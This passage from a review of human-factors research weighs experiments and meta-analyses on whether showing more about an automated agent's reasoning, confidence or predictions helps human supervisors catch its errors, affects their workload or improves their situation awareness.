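Their definition of a hit complicates this conclusion. Participants had to accept the correct plan and also judge correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, since it sometimes recommended the right vehicle despite an arithmetic error. Someone who accepted the right plan but misjudged the arithmetic did not score a hit, although they had not rejected good advice. The gap that disappeared may therefore partly reflect differences in how well participants spotted arithmetic errors, which the fuller display made easier.

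The rate of correct rejections did not change overall. Among participants with the fuller display, those with the less reliable Recommender rejected 76% of its wrong plans, while those with the more reliable one rejected 65%. The experimenters had planned this comparison in advance, but their broader test for an interaction between display and reliability was not significant, so the difference is suggestive at best. It fits the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people check a reliable system less and so can miss an error that the chart reveals. The experiment didn't record where participants looked, so they may instead have read the chart and misunderstood it.

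Rated trust followed reliability closely. Participants gave the more reliable Recommender 3.14 out of 5 and the less reliable one 2.30, and the display made no difference to these ratings. However, they still accepted about a third of the wrong plans from the more reliable Recommender. A person can trust a system about the right amount overall without being able to tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

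### Confidence labels and stated uncertainty

An agent could try to fill that gap by showing how sure it is each time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students and a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display, which showed how much weight the Recommender gave each score, and 100 with a fuller one that also showed its calculations. About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation.

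The fuller display produced a similar pattern to the invented example, but with smaller changes. Hits rose from about 86% to 91%, and correct rejections from 72% to 73%. Sensitivity increased from 1.81 to 2.15, and bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39. Over 100 missions, participants accepted about four more good recommendations and still accepted about seven bad ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best bias at that level of sensitivity is about −0.5, so agreeing slightly more often would have been better.

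The practice missions give a rough idea of how much the advice helped. Without the Recommender, participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. With it, they were right on about 82.5% of missions with the sparse display and about 86.5% with the fuller one, judging by their hits and correct rejections together. Advice with little explanation seems to have added nothing to what people could do alone. But there were only 20 practice missions, all at the start, and people may have improved afterwards.

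The confidence labels made no overall difference, either alone or combined with the fuller display. The labels were accurate. The training explained that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and the Recommender was right exactly that often. Participants did respond to the labels. They had more hits on "highly confident" missions than on "somewhat confident" ones (91% against 87%) but fewer correct rejections (64% against 74%). Their bias was −0.53 on "highly confident" missions and −0.23 on "somewhat confident" ones, while their sensitivity hardly differed. The two kinds of mission were equally common, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

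A confidence label shows how often recommendations of this kind are wrong, but not what might be wrong with a particular one. In this experiment, a low-confidence label alone was not a good reason to reject the advice, since advice that is right 60% of the time is still more likely to be right than the alternative. The label might have helped by prompting participants to examine the bar charts more carefully when confidence was low. They did spend longer on those missions, but the fuller display helped them no more on those than on the others.

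Other experiments fit this explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which an aid advised pilots about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. But the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice. Some pilots reported doing so, which meant they also rejected the occasional correct recommendation. In a task with dot images, Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage, so the wording of the labels is probably not the problem.

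Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish confidence labels from information about uncertainty in the environment, such as the line about fog in Mercado's experiment. The fog line concerns one input to the plan. The operator still has to work out whether the fog matters for this mission, but knows what to check and may have just read a message about the weather. A confidence label is a single rating of the output, and the operator can only decide how far to believe it.

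This may partly explain why uncertainty information improved correct rejections in Mercado's experiment while labels did not change sensitivity in this one. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in why the agent was wrong and how many wrong plans each person saw.

Labels have another weakness that this experiment could not reveal, because its labels were always accurate on average. An agent that misses an important fact cannot account for it when estimating its confidence. It may then report high confidence in a bad plan, and participants were most inclined to agree when reported confidence was high.

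### Withholding the advice, warning the person and raising the stakes

If people use explanations mainly to agree with advice, one remedy is to keep the explanation and withhold the advice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, a second saw the system's final score for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had calculated that score. The recommendations were correct on 82.5% of missions.

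When participants had recommendations, they chose the right vehicle more often with extra information (91%) than without it. When they had none, the extra information made no significant difference. The experimenters had expected it to help more without recommendations. However, a direct test found no significant difference in its benefit with and without recommendations, so the experiment doesn't establish that extra information helps only alongside a recommendation.

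Participants were right on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without them, which counts against withholding the advice, at least in this task. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right on 82.5%, so the person and the system together did better than the system alone.

Only thin evidence supports the argument for withholding advice, which is that people scrutinize information more closely without it. After each choice, participants who had extra information said whether that information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but too small to show that people become much more vigilant without recommendations. When participants received recommendations, extra information again made them better at telling good advice from bad and more inclined to agree with the agent.

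Another remedy is to warn people when their trust is wrong. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this by telling participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully. The instruction did not make them more accurate or add to the benefit of a fuller display, which again improved accuracy. Like a confidence label, an instruction to be careful doesn't identify what might be wrong.

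Higher stakes did help people catch errors. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, used a payment scheme to make some missions riskier than others. Participants could pay to check the agent's advice with a calculator. On high-risk missions, they rejected more of the wrong advice and checked more often.

The fuller display in this experiment didn't make decisions more accurate, but people checked the advice less often when they had it. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because participants saved time without becoming less accurate. That is fair for this task, but the result also suggests that people treat an explanation as a substitute for checking, and an explanation can only replace a check if it would reveal the same errors. A supervisor who stops using the calculator because the agent's reasoning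 looks sensible has given up an independent source of evidence.

### When fuller displays led to worse judgement

According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment with a similar task that greater transparency led people to agree with the agent more, reject less of its wrong advice and become worse at telling good advice from bad (*Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*).

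This problem is more serious than the one in the invented example. That supervisor's judgement improved, so a change of attitude would have been enough to reduce the number of bad plans. Here judgement got worse, so greater scepticism could only have reduced one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not always process the extra information well enough to check the advice. If so, a detailed explanation could simply reassure them, because an agent that displays a lot of reasoning seems thorough. That would explain the extra agreement. It might also explain the loss of sensitivity, if people glanced at the agent's reading of the map instead of doing their own. Testing this hypothesis would require recording what people looked at before they agreed, for example with eye tracking or a display that hides each item until the participant asks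 for it. Gegoff and colleagues recommend both methods for future work.

Most experiments in this line of research found that showing more helped overall, and reviews that pool them with other work lean the same way. People fairly consistently accepted more of the agent's good recommendations when it showed more, though the result of Bhaskara and colleagues is an exception. Their result is harder to dismiss when the question is whether people catch the agent's errors, because the Western Australian experiments with fuller displays mostly found no improvement on that measure. The best evidence of improvement there is still Mercado's, which is based on only three wrong plans per person per display.

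### What trust ratings miss

Trust ratings are a poor guide to which of these displays worked. In the confidence-label experiment, they rose from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5 with the fuller display. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment on withholding advice, they rose from 2.14 to 2.57 from the lower to the higher level of extra information. In Gegoff and colleagues' reliability experiment, they didn't change with the fuller display.

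In all these comparisons, the agent was equally reliable whichever display people saw. We still can't tell from the ratings whether trust became better calibrated, because nobody knows what score out of five would be right for an agent that is 75% reliable.

In one of the RoboLeader experiments, participants accepted fewer of the convoy agent's wrong recommendations when it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, than when it gave none. They did not reject correct recommendations more often. The benefit disappeared when the agent also showed the time at which it had received its information, which participants may have found hard to interpret. Participants rated their trust in the agent lowest with the display that gave only the reason, even though they were best at rejecting its mistakes with that display.

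## Does showing more raise workload or improve awareness?

Supervisors of an agent that is already at work often can't stop to read, as someone deciding whether to accept a plan usually can, because they have to keep track of the agent while doing their own job.

Extra information could raise workload, because a new panel is one more thing to scan and takes the eyes off other things. It could also lower workload, because someone who sees a robot stop has to look around and guess why unless an icon gives the reason. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) described both possibilities in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* before testing them on U.S. Army aviators. They predicted that the extra information would lower workload overall.

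Showing more could also either improve or reduce awareness. Reasons and forecasts should help people understand and anticipate the agent, but while reading them, people may miss what is happening around them.

The two effects on workload may also cancel out. If a display makes people read more but guess less, their workload ratings might not change, and an experimenter could not tell it apart from a display that had no effect.

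### Workload ratings mostly stay flat

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people monitor the ASM, the small supply robot, while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each person used four displays, in varying order. The simplest showed the robot's goal, its resources and its view of its surroundings. The second added the main motive behind the robot's plan, such as saving time. The third added predictions, such as when the robot would arrive and what resources it would use on the way. The fourth marked uncertain information with auras around the icons.

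Workload did not differ between the displays. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) had reported the same result in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*. The 2017 result is fairly convincing because the same people used all four displays, so it doesn't depend on comparing different people's ideas of hard work. However, the experimenters also measured cognitive processing, which increased with the fuller displays. People may have done more mental work without feeling that their workload was higher.

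In the RoboLeader experiments, each participant saw only one level of transparency. The first experiment, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), divided 60 participants into three groups. Each participant guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city on three half-hour missions, while clicking on hostile targets in the camera feeds and answering messages from a commander. RoboLeader suggested six route changes per mission, two of them wrong. The first group saw only the suggestions. The second also saw a reason for each one, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information.

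The groups did not differ significantly in NASA-TLX scores, pupil size, or the number and length of eye fixations, although only 12 people per group had complete eye-tracking data. But this experiment was unlikely to reveal an increase in workload, because giving the reason added only a few words to a message and the simulation paused while the participant decided. Wright and colleagues also calculated that 60 people would give them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

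*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, reports an experiment in which 180 people played an online game that ran without pauses. Players defended cities from missiles, with three new ones appearing every four or five seconds. In some sessions, an agent helped them aim. Six groups each saw a different graphic, which conveyed a single SAT level, whereas most SAT experiments use cumulative displays.

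Again, workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group had a graphic, so this comparison doesn't show whether having one adds to workload. But the graphics did affect how well people played when they had to aim for themselves, and players with one of them played worse without reporting significantly different workload from the other groups. That graphic drew lines between the missiles in the order in which the agent would target them, and the share of threatening missiles that players hit was about nine percentage points lower than with no help. Another graphic marked threats with red squares, larger for the more urgent ones, and players who saw it improved by about seven points.

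Reading more information may also slow people down. Fuller displays did not change rated workload in either IMPACT experiment, but *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that participants in the second took longer to respond.

### Awareness of the agent and awareness of everything else

The ASM experiment, which tested participants with SAGAT-style questions about the robot, produced the best evidence that fuller displays improve awareness. When the display included predictions, participants understood the reasons for the robot's actions better than with the display that stopped at reasons. They also predicted the robot's future state better than with either of the simpler displays. Their basic perception of what the robot was doing did not change, and showing uncertainty brought no further improvement.

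The display accounted for about 6% or 7% of the variation in scores, which Skraaning and colleagues describe as a small effect. Comprehension improved when the display added predictions, which is odd because the SAT model assigns comprehension to Level 2, the agent's reasons. One possible explanation is that the simplest display already named the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, so the second display added little.

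A later experiment, in which people supervised a robot following a path, found no effect on awareness at all, according to Skraaning and colleagues.

Wright and colleagues instead asked participants about objects and people in the surroundings, the reasons for their own route choices, and what the convoy would meet next. The questions arrived during the mission as messages from the commander. A higher score means better awareness, and scores can be negative.

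| RoboLeader, first experiment (group averages) | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of surroundings | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Comprehension | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| Projection | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |

The group that saw the time of the report noticed significantly more of its surroundings than the group that saw only the reason. Comprehension did not differ significantly between the groups. Projection rose steadily across the three groups, and this upward trend was significant, although the overall comparison between groups fell just short of significance.

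Yet the people who saw the time accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that the people who saw the time watched their surroundings at the expense of their route decisions. If so, an awareness score can go up while supervision of the agent gets worse. A designer who looked only at the first three rows of the table would probably choose the display with the time, although the last row favors leaving it out.

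Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency, or relying on automation without checking it enough. By that measure, participants were most complacent when suggestions came without reasons. Of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons.

Wright and colleagues say that adding the time undid most of the benefit because its meaning was ambiguous. A participant who reads that a report of a bomb is four hours old still has to decide whether the bomb is likely to be there. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They would have needed another group that saw the same fact in a form that was easy to interpret, such as a label saying that the report was out of date.

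Two experiments tested whether it matters how much people already know. In the first, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. In the second, the map showed possible events on both routes. With this added information, the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency, though including the time of the report still seemed to encourage it. Reasons seem to help most when the supervisor has few other facts to check a suggestion against.

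In the second experiment, people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency did worse than others when the agent gave reasons. This could be a reason not to design one display for everybody. But the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the same questionnaire did not predict how many wrong suggestions people rejected in the first experiment, and the researchers also examined several other traits.

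These results don't fit well with the more confident summaries of the research. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarized the ASM and IMPACT experiments and wrote that people's performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. RoboLeader, which some of the same researchers studied, is a counterexample.

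### Automation that runs a whole procedure

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant with licensed crews, who supervise automation for a living.

The first two experiments covered automation in individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. The displays made this automation visible to the crews, and the results appeared to confirm that this improves human performance. In the third experiment, the automation took control of the plant and carried out operating procedures itself. The crews followed it on dedicated agent displays, but the benefit did not reappear.

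This is a warning for anyone applying the principle to language-model agents, which also carry out long sequences of actions. But the third experiment differed from the others in at least two ways. The automation did a different kind of job, and it had its own displays. Either difference might explain the missing benefit. A crew can see the state of one valve controller at a glance, but to follow an automated procedure, it has to keep up with each step the automation takes. The crew might still have kept up if the same information had appeared beside the equipment it concerned.

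Overload could also explain the failure in the third experiment. Skraaning and colleagues base their warning about overload on a 2009 experiment in HAMMLAB, a Norwegian research simulator. But the 2019 conclusions are about the benefits for crews' performance in general, and they do not establish that higher workload or poorer awareness caused the failure.

### The Army aviator study

The most direct claim that transparency raises workload comes from the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Vogl and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators, who had flown about 2,590 hours on average, on a desktop simulation of cockpit work. The aviators had four jobs to do at once:

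- press the right button within five seconds when a light came on
- retune a radio when they heard their own call sign
- keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick
- pump fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level

Software could take over any of these jobs. It estimated the aviator's workload from a model of what was happening in the simulation, without measuring the aviator. It picked a job to automate when the estimate rose too high and one to give back when the estimate fell too low. The software scored about 80% on most jobs, which is as good as a novice or slightly better.

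Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for every combination of two displays and two kinds of handoff. The transparent display had an extra panel showing estimated workload, the thresholds at which the software would act, and controls for changing how it made decisions. The opaque display had only the switches that turned automation on and off. When handoffs were voluntary, a switch changed colour to suggest one, and the aviator decided whether to make it. When they were forced, the software made them itself.

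Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays increased workload (p = .002, η² = .35) and that opaque ones gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005, η² = .29). Both effects are large, as η² is the share of variation that the display accounts for. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aviation.

Their own tables support only part of this. The averages below include the most important individual measures. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the two performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. These averages use the original signs, so higher is better in every row except the first.

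| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

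The aviators rated their workload almost the same with the transparent display as with the other one, both on the NASA-TLX (p = .765) and on a ten-point scale every 30 seconds during the task (p = .563). Pupil size and heart measurements did not differ significantly either.

The large workload effect comes from an analysis that combined ten measures, including the performance scores. Such an analysis can show that two sets of scores differ, but the individual measures are needed to tell which display was more demanding. After correction for multiple comparisons, only multitasking efficiency and responses to the lights differed between the displays. Vogl and colleagues write that the transparent display made both worse, but according to their table of averages, both improved.

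Either the table has the wrong signs or the conclusion is backwards, perhaps because of the reversed scoring. In a follow-up analysis, Vogl and colleagues looked for the combination of measures that best separated the two displays. The reversed performance scores had positive weights in that combination, and opaque displays scored high on it. They took this to mean that people performed better with opaque displays, but high reversed scores mean worse performance. If the table is right, the extra panel improved performance on two measures without raising rated workload, which is closer to what they originally predicted.

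The awareness results have a similar problem. Comprehension was better with the opaque display, mostly when handoffs were forced, but projection was much better with the transparent one. The projection difference was among the largest in the study. The follow-up analysis is consistent with the table on this point, as it associates opaque displays with lower projection scores. The report's concluding section states that transparency supports projection, but then states the same about opacity.

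One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. Someone could answer that correctly without knowing what the automation was about to do, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect the kind of foresight that Level 3 information should provide.

One comprehension question was which jobs the software had done in the previous round. This may partly explain why voluntary handoffs improved comprehension even more than the opaque display did, since the aviators had made those decisions themselves. Aviators also spent less time watching the fuel task after choosing to hand it over than after the software took it from them, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust. Their case for voluntary handoffs is therefore stronger than their case for hiding information.

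### What separates the good results from the bad?

Competing tasks are an obvious possible explanation for the differing workload results. Vogl and colleagues argue that a busy aviator has no attention to spare for another panel, and that explanations should be given in training or shown only on request. But participants in the ASM and RoboLeader experiments also had other tasks, and their workload ratings did not rise. None of these three experiments varied the number of other tasks while keeping the displays the same, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

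Skraaning and Jamieson's results would make sense if information helped when it was shown next to the equipment and hindered when it was on a separate display. The ASM is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because it also used a separate display and still improved awareness. However, its designers had grouped the robot's plan, motive and predicted outcomes in one corner, as icons that people could read at a glance. To settle this, someone would have to compare the same information shown in both places.

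There is a little more evidence about text and graphics. Daronnat and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which people responded three times as fast to icons as to letters and numbers. But one of the six displays in the missile game, all of which were graphics, made people play worse than they had with no help. RoboLeader gave its reasons in short text, which helped people reject bad routes without raising their workload.

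Time pressure may matter more than any of these. People can spend a few extra seconds reading if the task pauses, but otherwise the reading takes time from other work, and they may miss a light or let a missile through even if their ratings of effort stay the same. This would fit the RoboLeader and missile results, but none of these experiments compared the same display with and without a pause.

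Of these explanations, only the choice of awareness measure has been tested directly. In the aviator study, participants answered SAGAT questions and rated their own awareness with SART in the same sessions. The SAGAT scores for comprehension and projection differed clearly between the displays, but none of the three SART scores did. Daronnat and colleagues used only a short form of SART, so their finding of no difference in awareness is weak evidence that the graphics did not affect it.

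The subject of the questions also matters. The ASM questions were about the robot, and people who saw more about the robot answered them better. RoboLeader's questions were mostly about the convoy and its surroundings, and the scores did not correspond to how well people caught the agent's mistakes. The useful questions for someone who has to decide when to step in are what the agent has done, why, and what it is about to do.

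## How strong is the laboratory evidence taken together?

Several researchers have tried to combine these experiments and have reached different conclusions. One meta-analysis reports large benefits, while a doctoral thesis finds little evidence that transparency helps in general. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

### Reviews that tally results

Even five experiments are hard to summarise because their results conflict. Bhaskara found that trust rose in the first IMPACT experiment only when the display included uncertainty. In an ASM experiment, trust rose when the agent showed its reasons, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Participants in the first IMPACT experiment rated the display as more usable when it showed reasons and uncertainty, but in the second, showing uncertainty lowered the ratings.

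Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft published another review in 2020, covering five experiments. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the review found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately and possible evidence that it improves awareness. It also found a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one experiment. More transparency did not consistently lead to better performance.

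Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, starting with 1,714 articles and keeping 17 studies, eight of them based on the SAT model. They marked each result as an increase, a decrease or no effect, and grouped the studies by what the participants had to do. People mostly did better with fuller displays when they responded to an agent's proposals, or when they supervised an agent and could step in. The results were unclear for people who only watched, partly because few of those studies measured performance. Only two studies found a rise in workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency is promising and does not add to workload, at least when people respond to proposals or supervise.

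A tally counts a study of 10 people the same as a study of 176, and small studies often miss real effects. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, while criticising a different review. If the true correlation between two measures is 0.29, a study with 24 participants has only a 41% chance of finding it statistically significant. Most such studies would enter a tally as "no effect". A tally can therefore understate the benefits of transparency, and it is weak evidence that workload stays the same. Van de Merwe and colleagues wanted to compare the studies more rigorously, but some of them reported hardly any statistics.

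A tally can also hide a trade-off. Van de Merwe and colleagues write that no study found a loss of decision accuracy, but overall accuracy can rise even if people reject wrong advice less often. Gegoff and colleagues note that fuller displays have sometimes reduced correct rejections, which a single mark for accuracy can't show.

### A large average benefit

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) pooled 81 studies and is the most favourable synthesis. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) gives the meta-analysis's main results as effect sizes. Researchers usually measure effect sizes in standard deviations and call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. A negative number for errors means that people made fewer of them.

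| Effect of adding or increasing transparency | Overall | Routine operation | When automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report that Sargent and colleagues also found a moderate gain in speed and better situation awareness.

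The last column matters most to a supervisor and is the least encouraging. When the automation failed, transparency reduced errors by less than half as much as in routine operation, and it increased dependence about four times as much. The two columns may draw on different studies, so the comparison is rough. But the result resembles the Recommender experiments, where fuller displays led people to accept more good advice but did little to help them reject bad advice.

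### Ten comparable experiments

Rajabiyazdi's University of Toronto thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (2023), was more selective. In a talk about the thesis, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, she explains that 46 randomised experiments met her criteria. Thirty measured task performance, 38 trust, 24 workload and 12 situation awareness. She then looked for experiments that compared a display with the same display plus one more type of information about the automation. Some experiments were not comparable with any others, and some had not reported usable data. That left ten she could pool, all on task performance.

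In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi writes that these ten experiments do not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not mean that transparency has no effect, since ten varied experiments could easily miss a useful benefit. She had not yet pooled the results on trust, workload or awareness, or assessed the risk of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish their successes but not their failures.

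Rajabiyazdi's result is therefore compatible with a positive average across the larger collection of Sargent and colleagues, who defined transparency more loosely and included raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm. Rajabiyazdi also asked whether transparency is a principle that designers can apply to any system, which cannot be determined from an average.

### Why an average is not enough for a designer

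The simplest way to pool experiments is to assume that they all measure the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis, which Rajabiyazdi used, drops this assumption. It allows transparency to help a great deal in some systems, slightly in others and perhaps do harm in a few, and it estimates the average of these true effects. Each experiment counts towards the average according to its weight:

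weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

Here v is the variance of the experiment's own result, which is smaller in larger studies, and τ² is the variance of the true effects across experiments. More precise experiments get more weight, but the weights become more equal when the true effects vary a lot.

The usual confidence interval shows how precisely we know the average. A prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new, comparable system is likely to fall:

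prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of experiments (about 2.3 for ten).

Suppose ten experiments show an average benefit of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.15 and a τ of 0.4. The confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so transparency almost certainly helps on average. But the prediction interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.4. If the true effects follow a bell curve with this average and τ, about one system in six would do worse with the fuller display. More experiments would give a more precise estimate of the average but would not reduce the variation between systems.

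A new display's effect in a particular system can differ from the average. A large average effect is a good reason to try the display, but if the prediction interval is wide, designers have good reason to test it before relying on it.

The true effects do seem to vary. In the ship-navigation experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, people followed an aid's advice more often, and avoided collisions by a wider margin, when they knew in advance what the aid took into account. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. The first finding is less certain, because it comes from a comparison with an earlier experiment in which the aid used a different algorithm. In Short's study, people deciding whether to close a school because of forecast snow trusted the forecast highly whether or not they saw the raw data behind it. Rajabiyazdi gave 24 chemical engineering students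 an aid that judged the condition of hydraulic parts, and found no evidence that showing its rationale improved their trust, workload or performance.

The effect can change even within one laboratory's task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* pools six experiments from the University of Western Australia in a random-effects analysis. On average, fuller displays increased hits and sensitivity, made correct decisions faster and lowered rated workload. They did not improve correct rejections, and they made people more inclined to agree with the advice. But sensitivity did not improve significantly in either of the two newest experiments. In one, participants studied each mission before any advice appeared, and sparse and full displays alternated unpredictably. The researchers suspect these changes weakened the benefit.

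They also avoided one source of publication bias by including their own disappointing results. Their average is probably a fair guide to this vehicle task, but we can't tell from it how much the effect would vary in other tasks.

### Students and shared simulations

Twelve of the 17 studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues tested people with no expertise in the job, typically university students or local residents. Only four tested what the reviewers call subject matter experts, and in two of these the experts were ordinary car drivers. The other two tested licensed nuclear operators and airline pilots.

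This could bias the results in either direction, because experts may already know what a display would tell them, or they may get more out of it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* offers some evidence that practice matters. In its second experiment, the fuller display made no difference to sensitivity in the first block of 50 missions, but it gave a moderate advantage (0.60) in the last block. An experiment that ends while people are still learning could therefore miss a benefit. However, this comparison involved only about 30 people per display, and they were still not experts after 150 missions in an afternoon.

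The experiments are also not all independent, because five of the 17 studies used just two simulated systems, with three on the ASM and two on IMPACT. If the ASM's icons are unusually clear, or IMPACT's bad plans unusually easy to spot, that would affect several results at once. More than half of the studies had a military setting, and the review found none based on coactive design.

### More information, or a different kind?

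All 17 studies added information cumulatively. A typical SAT experiment compares Level 1 with Levels 1 and 2, and then with all three. Suppose that people make the right decision 70% of the time with Level 1, 80% when Level 2 adds reasons, and 85% when Level 3 adds predictions. The gains of ten and five points would not necessarily be the separate effects of reasons and predictions, because this design never tests predictions without reasons.

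But each display also holds more information than the last, so some other relevant fact might have helped just as much, or people might have done better because they looked longer at a busier screen. The extra five points from predictions were measured only in people who already had the reasons. Predictions without reasons might have added the full 15 points, or nothing, so this experiment can't show whether a designer with room for only one addition should choose reasons or predictions.

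Experiments would be more informative with four displays instead of three: basic information alone, with reasons, with predictions, and with both. The experimenters would also need a display that adds the same amount of another kind of information, such as more detail about the agent's current state, to separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount. Daronnat and colleagues came closer than most to this design by giving each group in their missile game a graphic for a single level. They did not test combinations, though, so their results don't show how the levels work together.

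Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis doesn't remove this problem. Her comparison groups displays that go from one type of information to two with displays that go from two to three, although the last item added to a crowded screen may have much less effect than the first explanation added to a bare one.

Most experiments also combine extra information with a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues separated the two in their experiment on withholding advice, but their displays were still cumulative. They class the fullest display as Level 3 because it shows the projected impact of conditions such as traffic, but it could equally count as Level 2 because it explains how the system reached its answer.

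### Does better awareness lead to better performance?

The SAT model depends on the right information improving awareness and better awareness improving performance. Researchers have studied the link from awareness to performance far more than they have studied transparency.

Endsley's analysis found an average correlation of about 0.46 between situation awareness and performance, but critics faulted it for leaving out non-significant results. With 24 participants, the median in these studies, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant on Endsley's one-tailed test. When Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and included all 241 reported effects, more than half of which Endsley's method would have left out, the average fell to 0.29.

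A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) covered 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which means awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects, similar in purpose to a prediction interval, was −0.15 to 0.60. They conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that major theories of situation awareness may need revising.

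*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026) is more positive. This meta-analysis of 265 effects from 87 studies finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Its disagreement with Bakdash and colleagues may be mostly about wording, because they called 0.29 a medium effect in 2020 and then called the link weak on average in 2021.

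None of these correlations shows that awareness causes good performance. A skilled operator may be better at both, and someone whose task is going well has more attention left for noticing things.

Even if the link is causal, it is probably too weak to explain the large benefits that Sargent and colleagues report. In the ASM experiment, the display accounted for 6% or 7% of the variation in awareness scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. If awareness affects performance with a strength of 0.26, the display's effect on performance through awareness is about 0.25 × 0.26, or 0.065. That corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.99 for errors in the meta-analysis.

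The best objection to this calculation is that many experiments measure the wrong kind of awareness. Endsley argued that not all awareness is relevant to every performance measure. In RoboLeader, for example, noticing more of the surroundings did not help people reject bad routes. Imprecise tests also make correlations look weaker than they are. But even if both true correlations were twice as high, the effect through awareness would be only a little over half a standard deviation.

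Displays may reduce errors mainly by doing part of the participants' task for them. The bar charts in the Western Australian experiments, for instance, add up the effects of weather and traffic. Testing this explanation would require measuring awareness and decisions together, which experimenters rarely do. Van de Merwe and colleagues found six studies in which people responded to proposals. Only one of these measured awareness, and its two measures gave conflicting results.

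## How do the three levels map onto a language-model agent?

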